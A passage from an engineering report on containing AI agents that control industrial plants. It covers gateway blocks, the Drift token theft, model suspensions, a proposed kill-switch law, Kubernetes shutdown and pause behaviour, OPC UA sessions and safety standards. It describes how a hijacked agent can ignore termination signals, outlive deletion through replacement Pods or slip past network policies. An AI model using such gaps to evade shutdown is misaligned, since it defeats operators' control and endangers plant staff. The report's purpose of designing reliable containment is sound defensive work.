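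Blocking the agent at the gateway is also faster than changing a policy. If the agent commanded the valve directly and an intruder opened it fully, the level would rise from 3 metres to the float switch in six minutes. A policy change that took five minutes would use up most of that time, and the valve would still be open when it took effect. A gateway block could refuse the next command and start the fallback controller within seconds. If the agent is cut off in the cloud, equipment at the plant has to detect the loss, for example with a watchdog.

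| | Cut in the cloud | Cut at the plant boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | From immediate (network ACL) to several minutes (policy) | From the next command, if the gateway blocks it |
| Plant's internet link is down | Plant staff can't reach the controls, though colleagues elsewhere may | Works |
| Provider's management functions are down | May fail | Works |
| Agent's other powers | A full denial removes those that depend on the role | Agent can still delete data or write to another plant |
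| Evidence | Disk snapshot and the provider's log of requests | Log of what reached the plant, including refused commands |

Isolating the agent at the plant matters even when the internet link is down and the agent can't reach the tank, because commands are still waiting in the queue. A block that relies on an ordinary firewall rule also needs testing, since the plant's firewall may treat open connections the way AWS's security groups do.

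Neither way of cutting off the agent preserves all the evidence. Blocking the agent at the plant leaves it running with its memory intact, and the gateway can record what it keeps trying to do, but a hijacked agent can meanwhile erase files. Stopping the cloud machine prevents this but loses the memory, and a snapshot taken beforehand saves only the disk.

The plant should therefore usually act first, by blocking the agent at the gateway and starting the fallback. The cloud team can then isolate the agent's machine with a network ACL and, at the same time, deny its role all permissions, because the denial may take a few minutes to take effect. The team can then take a snapshot and stop the machine. The block at the plant must stay in place until someone has emptied the queue. Before emptying it, they should copy the waiting commands, which may be the best record of what the agent was about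 to do.

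## Agents sold as a service: the Salesloft Drift revocation of August 2025

A company that rents an agent as a service lacks even the controls it would have in its own cloud account, because the agent runs on the supplier's side. The customer can cut off the service's access to the customer's own systems, and the supplier can cut off every customer at once. Both happened in August 2025, after an intruder stole access tokens from Drift, an AI product from the software company Salesloft that chats with visitors on company websites. Drift does not control industrial equipment, but an agent that does could get its access through the same kind of token.

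### How Drift got access to its customers' systems

Drift can send information it collects from a website visitor to Salesforce, a widely used database of customers and sales. To allow this, an administrator logs in to Salesforce and approves the connection. Salesforce then issues an access token, a code that works as a temporary pass, and a refresh token, which Drift can exchange for new access tokens later. This is called delegated access, and the usual standard for it is OAuth. The administrator never gives Drift a password and can withdraw the approval at any time. However, anyone who copies the tokens can also use them.

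Some of Drift's other connections used API keys, which the customer creates in the connected application and copies into Drift. The supplier can delete its copy, but a stolen copy works until someone cancels the key in the application that issued it.

### Twelve days of misuse and a month of repairs

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's code repositories from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the case (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the intruder used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The intruder seems to have been looking mainly for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that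 it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft claims more than 5,000 customers, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

The table also includes dates from Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, Martin's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*, and Workday, a business-software company that was a Drift customer.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | Action |
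|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| 23 August | Workday | Learned of the problem, disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens |
| 27 August | Salesforce | Disabled its connection with Drift |
| 28 August | Salesforce | Disabled its connections with all other Salesloft products, as a precaution |
| 28 August | Google | Announced that it had revoked Drift's tokens for Google email accounts, after finding misuse there too |
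| 5 September | Salesloft | Took Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce | Restored the connections with Salesloft, except Drift |
| 16 September | Salesloft | Brought Drift back, at first without some of its integrations |

The revocation on 20 August was quick and complete for the Salesforce tokens, but it came 12 days after the first known misuse and could not recover the stolen data. Customers had to search their records for passwords and keys that the intruder might have found, and replace them, because those credentials would still work without Drift.

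They also had to cancel their API keys themselves, one application at a time. Salesloft could not do this for them.

Salesloft at first underestimated the damage, saying that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google advised every customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A customer who relied on Salesloft's first statement could have left other connections open for eight days.

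Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security notes, did not mention that someone had stolen tokens. Reconnecting gave Drift new tokens. Salesloft hired Mandiant's investigators only on 26 or 28 August (its notices give both dates), and their summary dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. The published accounts don't report any misuse of the new tokens, but customers who reconnected immediately were trusting a system that outside investigators had not yet examined. *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks disconnected the supplier as soon as it learned of the breach, which was the safer choice.

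### Agents that keep working on old data

As a precaution, Salesforce also cut off Salesloft's main sales product for ten days from 28 August, although nobody had found signs of misuse there. Clari/Salesloft told customers that both systems would continue to run independently. Most of the product's AI agents would keep working with data from the last synchronisation. Rules that depended on updates from Salesforce would not run, and the forecasting page might show outdated figures. Before reconnecting, Salesloft's staff contacted each customer to reconcile the two sets of records.

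Old data that would only be a nuisance in sales can be dangerous in a plant. Suppose an outside service controls the inlet valve of the tank from the earlier sections, and someone revokes its permission to read the level but not its permission to write commands to the valve. The last reading was 2.8 metres, slightly below the target of 3, so the service keeps 36 cubic metres an hour flowing in to raise the level, while 30 flow out. The level rises by 3 metres an hour and reaches the float switch after 34 minutes.

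The plant should therefore revoke the service's write permission before its read permission, or revoke both together. The command gateway can also require each command to include the time of the reading it is based on, and refuse commands based on old readings. Checking only the time the command was sent would not catch this fault, because every command is new.

### What the customer can stop

A plant that rents an agent has four main ways to contain it.

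| Action | What it stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the integration in the plant's own software | New work orders or settings through that integration | The service's other integrations, and orders it has already created |
| Revoke the service's authorisation | Use of the revoked tokens, including stolen copies | API keys, tokens for other systems, and sometimes an access token that has not yet expired |
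| Block the service at the plant boundary | Commands to the controllers | Work orders that reach staff through the business network |
| Ask the supplier to stop the service | Possibly everything | Whatever the supplier has overlooked |

The first three work without the supplier's help. The customer usually has no access to the supplier's machines, which may also serve other customers, so it can't freeze the program or inspect its memory. It also can't confirm that queued jobs have ended, and a job still waiting on the supplier's side could run when someone restores the connection.

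Customers also depend on what the supplier chooses to tell them. CyberScoop reported that, in September 2025, Salesloft had still not explained how the intruder got into its code repositories or cloud environment. The records on the receiving side were more useful. Larsen and colleagues found that the intruder had deleted its query jobs in Salesforce without affecting the logs. Similarly, a plant's best evidence would be the log of its own command gateway.

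Salesloft published the network addresses that genuine Drift traffic came from and told its partners to treat successful connections from anywhere else as suspect. A gateway could apply this rule in advance by refusing a valid token from any other address. This would stop a thief who uses the token elsewhere, but not an intruder who sends commands from inside the supplier's system.

Credentials that expire also limit the damage. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them so that agents don't "operate in perpetuity". In a plant, however, an expired credential isolates the agent. If a one-hour credential renews after 30 minutes and the gateway raises an alarm when renewal fails, operators have half an hour to prepare for the handover.

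### Work orders and setpoints that outlast the service

A maintenance service might never send commands to machines, only create work orders that technicians carry out. Suppose it orders technicians to take a standby cooling pump out of use on Monday for a new bearing, and is due to create a second order on Thursday to return the pump to use. If someone revokes the service's access on Tuesday, it cannot create the second order. The plant then runs without a standby pump, and perhaps nobody notices until the main pump fails.

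A hijacked maintenance service causes the opposite problem. A false order to close a cooling valve stays in the plant's system after the revocation, and a technician has no reason to distrust it. Planners therefore need a list of everything the service created or changed. They should hold the open orders until someone has checked each one, rather than cancel them all, which could also leave the standby pump out of use.

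When an optimisation service that writes setpoints loses access, the PLC normally holds the last value, as it would with any other agent. But a supplier can cause this at hundreds of sites in the same minute. If an energy service were holding back 200 kilowatts of cooling in each of 1,000 buildings, ending its access everywhere could add 200 megawatts to the grid's load almost at once. This could cause a problem for the grid even if every building's fallback controller worked perfectly. The supplier's helpdesk would also get calls from all its customers at the same time, so no plant should count on its help in the first hour.

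A supplier that has to revoke all access could reduce these effects by disconnecting sites in groups, a few minutes apart. This is sensible for a software fault, but if tokens have been stolen, it would leave the last group exposed the longest.

### When the supplier loses its own model

A service can also stop because of a decision about the model it uses. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to "abruptly" disable both models for all its customers to comply. Presumably, it could not reliably tell who was a foreign national. Its other models remained available.

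Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disputed that the finding justified a recall. Either way, the reason was unrelated to how well an agent was working for a particular customer, so a plant could have monitored its agent perfectly and still had no warning.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to a company post that Willison (2026) quotes. McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that the models returned on 1 July after 19 days, although customers using them through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft waited longer. McCann also warns of new safeguards and changes to access. A plant would therefore have had to retest its agent before restoring the agent's authority.

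There seems to be no public account of a plant that lost an agent in this suspension. A plant whose supplier had built an agent on Fable 5 could have found the failure hard to recognise, because the supplier's program would still have been running and might have kept sending its heartbeat while every request to the model failed. The program should send the heartbeat only if it has recently received a valid answer from the model.

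The supplier might instead have switched to another model without telling anyone. This would have kept the service running, but the new model might have controlled the process less well. An untested replacement should at first only recommend actions while the fallback controller runs the process.

Future orders might affect only some users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls could lock an operator out of an agent that is still running the plant. The operator should therefore always be able to stop the agent without logging in with the model's developer.

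### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress is considering a more permanent power to order such stops. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take office in January. On 16 September, senators blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

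Lieu posted the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July. It covers AI systems whose computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Most suppliers of industrial agents would probably fall below these thresholds, but the developers of the models they use might not.

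Covered companies would have to be able to stop their models from producing answers, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and an AI system escaping its operator's control.

The bill only partly addresses physical systems that depend on the technology. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider the risk that a measure "could disrupt critical infrastructure" and a graduated set of measures, including "transitioning an operation dependent on such technology to a backup system". This transition is close to the handback that a plant needs, but the bill does not oblige the Secretary to require it. The bill also has no rule about safe states or the time a plant needs to take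 over.

The part on emergency orders gives plants less protection. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but this part does not repeat the bill's duty to consider infrastructure. The company must notify operators and users "to the extent practicable", but it does not have to do so before the shutdown. It may not know that a plant depends on its model through another supplier. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the Secretary has five days to decide, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The bill gives the plant no right of appeal.

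The penalty for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, so a developer would have a strong reason to shut down first and contact customers afterwards. If the bill passes, the rules that follow could correct this by requiring advance notice where the incident allows it. They can't make every shutdown gradual, because a dangerous model may have to stop immediately.

### Contract terms for a plant

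A plant can use a contract to settle who gets a warning, who may disconnect the service and what takes over, but not to override a government order or make a supplier keep stolen tokens valid.

The notice a supplier gives should depend on why it is stopping the service. If it plans to retire a model, the plant needs enough time to test the replacement, which may take months. In a security incident, the supplier should phone the control room, not just email the person who signed the contract. Some warning is often possible even then. Salesloft, for example, announced in advance that Drift would go offline on 5 September at 6 am. The contract should state both the promised notice and the time the plant needs, so that the two can be compared. If a shift takes 25 minutes to bring every loop under control, ten minutes' notice helps but is not enough. The supplier should also be free to stop the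 service without notice when it suspects an intruder, so the plant must be able to survive a stop without warning.

The local off switch should be at the command gateway, belong to the plant and work when the supplier is unreachable. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT gets to shut off an agent. In a plant, the operator on shift should be able to disconnect the service, and the supplier should still be able to stop its own program. The contract should let the operator disconnect the service without prior approval or a financial penalty. For instance, if the supplier's fee depends on the energy saved, hours when the plant runs on its fallback should not count against the plant, because it would then pay for every test of the switch. Untested switches seem to be common. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security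 and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

The contract should name the fallback controller and the conditions under which it can run the plant alone. The controller must work without the supplier's servers, including any that check software licences. For planned stops, the contract could also require the supplier to leave the plant in a state the fallback can hold. For the tank, this might mean returning the level from 4 metres to 3 before disconnecting.

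A few smaller terms would have helped Drift's customers and would help a plant:

- The supplier names the models and subcontractors it depends on and announces changes. Workday had to find out which of its own vendors used Drift. Salesloft already gives customers notice of new subcontractors that handle their data, so this is not an unusual request.
- After a stop, the supplier confirms in writing which queued jobs it has cancelled, and keeps its logs and any copy of the agent's memory for investigators.
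- Only the plant can reconnect the service, after comparing the two sides' data and checking the current settings.

These terms give the plant a claim for compensation if the supplier breaks them, but they don't physically make the equipment safe. A small plant may also have to accept the supplier's standard contract. It can still install its own gateway and fallback controller, which don't depend on the contract. If it can't afford them, it should buy the service only for advice and have its operators enter the settings.

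## Agents in containers on a plant server

A company can avoid depending on a cloud provider or a supplier by running its agent on a server inside the plant. Its own staff can then stop the agent or copy its memory even when the internet link is down. But the server may also run the plant's controllers, so stopping the agent carelessly can stop the controllers too.

### Virtual controllers at Audi

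A PLC is traditionally a box in a cabinet near the machine. A virtual PLC does the same job as software on an ordinary server. Audi uses virtual PLCs from Siemens in its body shop at Böllinger Höfe in Neckarsulm, Germany, to make the body of a Lamborghini model. According to Robotics & Automation News (2025), Audi had begun integrating them by late March.

The virtual PLCs run on Edge Cloud 4 Production, a platform made up of a few local servers that Audi keeps near the production line, according to Volkswagen Group's *From industrial PCs to cloud servers*. Audi also describes a laboratory test in which the head of its Production Lab unplugged one server and two others kept the simulated production running without interruption. The result is encouraging, but a planned test with simulated production is weaker evidence than surviving a real failure in the body shop would be.

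The virtual PLCs include a safety function certified by the German testing organisation TÜV. If someone stopped the servers, a fail-safe system like this should halt the machines. People near the robots would probably be safe, but production would stop.

Siemens distributes the virtual PLC through its Industrial Edge software, and Audi can use the same software to run AI models on the shop floor, according to another Siemens page. In its announcement, Audi names Broadcom's virtualisation software but doesn't mention Kubernetes or an AI agent. The following example is therefore hypothetical. It assumes a plant that has a few local servers like Audi's and uses Kubernetes to run virtual PLCs and an AI agent side by side.

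### Containers and Kubernetes

A container packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from other programs on the same computer. An orchestrator decides which server runs each container and replaces containers that fail. Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, runs containers in units called Pods. On each server, a program called the kubelet starts and stops the Pods.

Engineers normally tell Kubernetes how many copies of a program to run, and Kubernetes starts or stops copies to maintain that number. This helps keep a web shop online, but it makes containment harder, because Kubernetes starts a replacement when someone shuts an agent down.

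### What happens when someone deletes the agent

Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes the normal sequence for deleting a Pod:

1. Kubernetes marks the Pod as terminating and starts a countdown, which lasts 30 seconds by default.
2. If engineers have written a closing routine, the kubelet runs it. For an agent, this could return the settings to normal.
3. The kubelet has a TERM signal sent to the program, which asks it to finish.
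4. If the program is still running when the countdown ends, it gets a KILL signal, which it cannot ignore.

A healthy agent can use the 30 seconds to finish its current step, but a hijacked one can ignore the TERM signal and keep writing commands until the countdown ends. On the tank from the earlier sections, 30 seconds with the inlet fully open would raise the level by about 12 centimetres, which is usually harmless. A robot arm could complete several movements in that time. If the kubelet restarts during the countdown, the agent gets the full 30 seconds again.

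In a forced deletion, Kubernetes removes the Pod from its records immediately, without waiting for confirmation that the program has stopped. According to the documentation, the program may continue to run indefinitely. This could happen if the server has lost contact with the rest of the system. The security team's screen would then show no agent while the agent was still controlling the plant.

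Kubernetes may replace an agent after it is deleted. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* describes the component that keeps a set number of Pods running. If that number is one and someone deletes the agent's Pod, the ReplicaSet creates another. It stops counting the old Pod as soon as the shutdown countdown begins, so the replacement can start while the old agent is still running, and both may write to the same equipment for up to half a minute. If the original was hijacked through a document it read, the replacement may read the same document and be hijacked too.

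Killing only the program inside the Pod has a similar result, because the kubelet restarts the program. If it keeps crashing, the delay before each restart grows from 10 seconds to 20, then 40, up to five minutes, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

To keep the agent stopped, the team has to scale it to zero by changing the required number of copies from one to zero. Kubernetes then deletes the existing Pod and doesn't create another. The team should make this change in the Deployment, the higher-level component that usually manages the ReplicaSet, because the Deployment could otherwise restore the old number. Some companies also run a program that compares the whole system with a stored description and corrects any differences, so the team needs to change that description too.

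Scaling to zero uses the same countdown, so a hijacked agent still has 30 seconds to send commands unless the plant has already blocked it at the command gateway.

### Keeping the evidence

Deleting the Pod erases the agent's memory and any files in the Pod's temporary storage. Rozen (2026), in *AI Agent Incident Response in Cloud-Native Environments*, argues that investigators need to know which prompts and documents the agent received, which tools it used and what the model output. He recommends cutting off the agent's outside access while its process keeps running. Rozen heads a company that sells software for recording this evidence, so he has a commercial interest in the advice. It's still sensible when information exists only in memory, but a plant that stores the agent's prompts and tool calls on another machine would lose much less evidence by deleting the Pod.

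Pausing the container preserves its memory. Linux can suspend all the processes in a container and resume them later. Kubernetes has no ordinary command for this, so someone has to do it on the server itself.

Kubernetes can also restart a paused agent. Many Pods have a liveness probe, a regular check that the program is responding. A paused program doesn't respond, so after several failed checks the kubelet kills the container and starts a new one. With a check every 10 seconds and a limit of three failures, the evidence in the paused container would last about half a minute. Engineers should leave the probe out of the agent's Pod and rely on the PLC's watchdog to detect a silent agent.

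A paused agent uses no processor time, but it still occupies memory. If it was using too much before the pause, the controllers on the same server will still be short of memory. Kubernetes may then remove Pods to free memory, and one of them could be a virtual PLC.

### Network policies

A network policy restricts which connections a Pod can make or receive. It seems ideal for isolating an agent because the process keeps running, but Kubernetes' *Network Policies* describes several ways in which it can fail:

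- **An older policy may still permit the connection.** Policies add up, and Kubernetes allows anything that at least one of them allows. A new policy that permits nothing has no effect on a connection to the PLC that an older policy permits.
- **Existing connections may survive.** Kubernetes leaves this to the network plugin, the software that enforces the policies. Without a suitable plugin, a policy does nothing at all.
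- **The agent can still reach its own server.** Traffic between a Pod and the server it runs on is always allowed. If the command gateway uses that server's network address, the policy can't block the agent's access to it.
- **The policy takes time to apply.** Kubernetes doesn't show when the plugin has finished applying it.

Policies select Pods by their labels, so a team can prepare a quarantine policy in advance and apply it to the agent by changing its Pod's label. Policies that select Pods by the old label then no longer apply to the agent. The change can also remove the Pod from its ReplicaSet, which immediately starts a replacement. The team should therefore change the label first and then scale the agent to zero, because scaling first would delete the Pod they want to keep. The replacement may run for a few seconds between the two steps, which is another reason to block the agent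 at the gateway beforehand.

A policy can also apply to the wrong Pods. The documentation's example policy for blocking all traffic covers every Pod in a namespace (a named group of Pods). If the virtual PLCs share a namespace with the agent, copying this example could cut the PLCs off from the machines they control.

### Moving the controllers or stopping the server

If the agent may have broken out of its container, the team might want to move the virtual PLCs to another server before investigating. Moving a virtual PLC interrupts control unless a second one has already taken over, because Kubernetes never moves a running Pod. It stops the Pod and creates a near-identical one elsewhere. If the interruption lasted 20 seconds and the coolant stopped for that long, the reactor from the earlier example would warm by only 0.4 K. A robot line interrupted for the same time would probably stop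 and need a restart.

Stopping the server is certain to stop the agent on that machine, but it also stops every controller there. Kubernetes may then start a new copy of the agent on another server, so the team also has to scale the agent to zero copies.

Disconnecting the server from the network can leave two copies of the agent running. After a timeout, Kubernetes treats the server as failed and creates replacements for its Pods on other servers, but the originals may keep running. If the server has a separate network card for the plant's equipment and someone disconnects only the other card, both copies may be able to send commands. Stopping the kubelet doesn't stop the agent, because Pods continue to run without it.

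| Action | Agent's memory | Agent's open connections | Controllers on the same server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the Pod | Lost, and a replacement may start | Close when the program ends | Keep running |
| Scale to zero | Lost | Close when the program ends | Keep running |
| Pause the container | Preserved unless a health check fails | Stay open until the other side gives up | Keep running, but get no memory back |
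| Apply a network policy | Preserved | May survive | Keep running, but may lose their connections if the policy covers them |
| Move the controllers away | Preserved if the agent stays | Stay open | Stop and start again elsewhere |
| Stop the server | Lost | The PLC may keep the session open until it times out | All stop |

The best precaution is to give the agent its own server. Engineers can then pause the agent or switch off its server without touching a controller. A plant that can't afford another server should at least limit the agent's memory and processor time.

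### What remains when an OPC UA client vanishes

OPC UA is a common standard for exchanging data with industrial equipment. A PLC often acts as the server, and the agent or its command gateway connects as a client. The client opens a session, which works like a login.

The OPC Foundation's *5.7.2 CreateSession* explains that a session is independent of the network connection. If the connection breaks, the session stays open until the client has sent no requests for an agreed time. The server then closes it and aborts any unfinished requests. PLCnext's *OPC UA session*, which documents one family of controllers, gives a range of 10 seconds to one hour for this timeout.

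A long timeout is convenient when the network is unreliable, but it weakens isolation. If a team pauses an agent for 20 minutes and the timeout is an hour, the agent can continue in its old session as soon as someone resumes it. A timeout of 10 seconds would force it to log in again, and the PLC can reject the login.

Abandoned sessions can also prevent an operator's screen from connecting to the PLC. An agent that crashes right after each login could restart about 15 times in an hour, leaving a session open each time. If every session lasts an hour and the PLC accepts only 10 at a time, the abandoned sessions could use up all 10. A short timeout avoids this too.

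Closing a session leaves every value the client wrote in place, including those from an unfinished change. When a client sends several values together, the server may process them in any order and may write only some of them, according to OPC Foundation's *5.11.4 Write*. In some cases, the server passes a value to another system without knowing whether the equipment received it. The client is responsible for reversing an incomplete change, but it can't do so while it is isolated.

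In 2022, a user on the OPC Foundation's forum asked why the server doesn't handle this. The reply was that OPC UA connects to a process and is not a database. Many servers would have to read the old values before writing the new ones, and another client might change them in the meantime.

### A recipe change cut off halfway

A recipe is the set of values for making a particular product. To increase production in the reactor from the earlier example by 20%, an agent has to raise the feed so that the reaction gives off 360 kW of heat instead of 300 kW, and raise the coolant flow to remove the same amount.

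The agent raises the feed first, and someone isolates the agent before it raises the coolant. All the basic control loops keep working, and the PLC holds both settings exactly. But the reactor produces 60 kW more heat than the coolant removes, the same imbalance as in the earlier case of the more concentrated feed, so it reaches its limit after about 17.3 minutes.

Raising the coolant first is safer in the short term, but it doesn't solve the problem. If the isolation happens before the feed increases, the coolant removes 60 kW too much heat. By the same simplified calculation, the reactor is 5 K too cold after 12.5 minutes and 10 K too cold after 19.5 minutes. By then the reaction runs at half its normal rate, and unreacted feed builds up that can release its heat later if someone warms the reactor again.

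Isolation is more likely during a recipe change than at other times, because many of its triggers respond to unusual commands and a recipe change produces several of those. If isolation happened at random moments, it would rarely interrupt a change. An agent that changes the recipe 10 times a day and takes 20 seconds between the two commands is halfway through a change only 0.2% of the time. The command gateway can also leave a change half finished by itself if it accepts the new feed and refuses the new coolant flow.

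### Sending the recipe as a single change

The reply to Carina suggested using a method, which is a function on the server that a client can call with several values at once. Beckhoff's *Job methods* shows how a call like this passes its values to a program in the PLC. For the reactor, the change would work as follows:

1. The agent sends the feed and coolant settings in one call.
2. The PLC stores them without changing anything.
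3. The PLC checks that both values are present and within their limits, and that the coolant can remove the heat from the new feed.
4. If they pass, the PLC puts both into effect in the same program cycle and gives the new recipe a number. Otherwise, it keeps the old recipe.

If someone isolates the agent before the complete call arrives, the reactor stays at 300 kW. If they isolate it later, the PLC finishes the change without the agent, and the reactor runs at 360 kW with enough cooling. An operator can tell which happened from the recipe number. If the coolant valve takes 30 seconds to open, the surplus heat warms the reactor by only about 0.1 K.

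OPC UA already has a similar method for production orders. The OPC Foundation's *6.2.1.4 StoreAndStart Method* describes a single call that stores a whole order and starts it when the equipment is ready. The foundation's *6.2.1 ISA95JobOrderReceiverObjectType* also describes a method that only stores the order. A plant could let the agent use the store-only method and have an operator start each order.

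Alternatively, the client could send values one at a time, and the server could apply them only after a final confirmation. OPC UA does this for security certificates. OPC Foundation's *7.10.9 ApplyChanges* specifies that the server discards all pending changes if the client's session ends before the confirmation. This would be useful for recipes, but a plant should not copy the rule in OPC Foundation's *7.10.2 Transaction Lifecycle* that prevents other sessions from changing the certificates while one session has pending changes. If recipes followed that rule and the session timeout were an hour, isolating the agent could lock the operators out of the recipe for an hour. Sending all the values in a single call avoids this, because nothing stays pending between calls.

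Grouping the values can conflict with the gateway's limits on the size of each step. If the gateway allows changes of only 4% at a time, the agent can't raise production by 20% in one call. It can instead make five smaller changes, each raising the feed and the coolant together. If someone isolates the agent after the third change, the reaction gives off 336 kW and the coolant removes the same amount, so the temperature stays steady.

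A single call also can't cover work that takes hours, such as filling a vessel, heating it and emptying it. For these jobs, the PLC should run the sequence, and the agent should only choose the recipe and request the start. The PLC can then finish the current step after the agent is gone and wait at a point where the fallback controller or an operator can take over.

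## What the security agencies and the safety standards ask for

Between December 2025 and May 2026, government security agencies published three guides relevant to cutting an agent off from a plant. The agencies ask owners to prepare for failure but leave them nearly all the engineering. Two older standards, IEC 62443 on security and IEC 61511 on safety systems, are more exact, although neither was written with AI agents in mind. From January 2027, new machines sold in the European Union must also meet a new regulation.

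### Three guides from government agencies

The December 2025 guide from CISA and its partner agencies is the only one that covers both AI and industrial plants. CISA wants every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should set thresholds for reverting, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI's output. They should also include the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety procedures and incident plans.

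How urgent a handback is depends on whether the agent has breached a performance limit or a safety limit. If the agent on the tank holds the level well but no longer saves energy, operators can plan the handback for a quiet hour, but if the level strays half a metre from its setpoint, the fallback controller has to take over at once.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026) covers plant networks in general and doesn't discuss AI. Zero trust means that nobody gets access merely for being inside the network. It also assumes that an intruder has got in, so containment matters a great deal. CISA advises owners to decide in advance when and where to disconnect systems, and who may do it.

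The April guide also warns that cutting off a plant's network too aggressively can disrupt critical processes and lead to safety incidents. It advises security staff to work out with operators which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long. In some cases, CISA suggests starting with "soft segmentation" at a carefully defined point in the network. For an agent, the obvious point is the command gateway, because a block there stops the agent's commands without affecting the operators' screens.

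CISA says an intruder on the safety system's network can justify shutting down the whole plant, since losing money is better than running without reliable protection, but an intruder on a disconnected engineering workstation may not. A hijacked agent that controls a live setpoint lies somewhere between these cases, so the owner has to decide without a CISA example to follow.

The third guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* from May 2026, deals directly with LLM agents, but in office IT. Agencies from four other countries helped write it, including CISA and the National Security Agency from the US. The guide recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and it should lose permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. People must approve its high-impact actions,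 and the system's designers or operators decide which actions those are.

| | CISA, December 2025: AI in plants | CISA, April 2026: plant networks | Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026: agents in IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Conventional automation or manual control | Network zones that can run alone; backups and standby equipment | Reduced operation, or a return to an earlier version of the agent |
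| Threshold for leaving the AI | Owner sets performance and safety limits | Not covered | Unexpected behaviour, without figures |
| Human approval | Little active control by AI without a person involved | Named people may disconnect systems | Needed before high-impact actions |
| Isolation | Ways to bypass or replace the AI | Planned with operators, perhaps in stages | Automatic loss of permissions; high-risk agents kept apart |
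| Incident plan | Covers attacks on the AI and its failure | Review every quarter, test every year | Tested steps to detect, contain and recover |
| Left open | How quickly the fallback must take over | What to do about a hijacked setpoint | What equipment does when the agent stops |

None of the guides discusses bumpless transfer or how to find and correct settings that an agent leaves in a controller. No single time limit could suit both a reactor and a robot arm, but the agencies could have asked each owner to work out the process safety time and compare it with how long a handback takes.

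The Australian Signals Directorate suggests using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, but this may suit plants badly. In simulations by Vyas and Mercangöz, a language model in this role did slightly worse than no check, and fixed rules did best. This is some reason to rely on the fixed limits that the Directorate also recommends.

### IEC 62443 and essential functions

IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. The part on whole systems, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), starts from the principle that security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures. It warns that ordinary IT security measures can often cause such a loss. A security action may sometimes interrupt a non-essential function temporarily. Owners decide which functions are essential when they assess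 the risks.

Essential functions include safety functions, control of the equipment, and the operators' ability to see and operate it. A firewall rule that stops an agent but also blanks the operators' screens would therefore violate the standard's principle, and so would an access rule that locks out an operator in an emergency.

Whether the agent is essential depends on what can replace it. If only the agent can command the tank's valve, isolating the agent interrupts control of the tank. Once a tested fallback controller is ready, the agent is no longer essential, and the security team can isolate it without violating the principle. A fallback is therefore almost a requirement for connecting the agent.

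The standard also requires a control system at the two highest of its four security levels to be able to block all communication across its boundary, which the standard calls island mode. The system must also be able to block all communication if the boundary device fails, without disturbing the safety system. Essential functions must keep working in both cases. A plant that meets these requirements can lose a cloud agent, or its whole internet link, and still control its equipment.

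Island mode does not stop an agent that runs inside the boundary, such as one in a container on a plant server. If that agent were hijacked, it would stay connected to the PLCs while outside experts lost their access. The agent therefore needs its own zone, with the command gateway as the only way out.

The standard requires that the system can put its outputs into a predetermined state if an attack makes normal operation impossible. The owner can choose whether an output loses power, holds its last good value or moves to a fixed value.

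The rules for individual components may soon change in Europe. CENELEC's draft amendment, *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), would modify the clause on essential functions, so buyers should check which version of the standard a supplier's certificate refers to.

### IEC 61511 and the safety system

IEC 61511 requires an ordinary control system to be separate enough from the safety instrumented system that faults in the control system cannot compromise the safety functions. An agent belongs to the ordinary control system, so it may read the state of the tank's float switch but must not be able to disable the switch or move its limit. A good test is whether the float switch would still shut the inlet if the agent, the gateway and their servers all stopped working or sent the worst commands they could.

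People sometimes have to bypass a safety function, for example to repair its sensor. The standard requires keys or passwords on bypass switches. The plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures reduce the risk enough.

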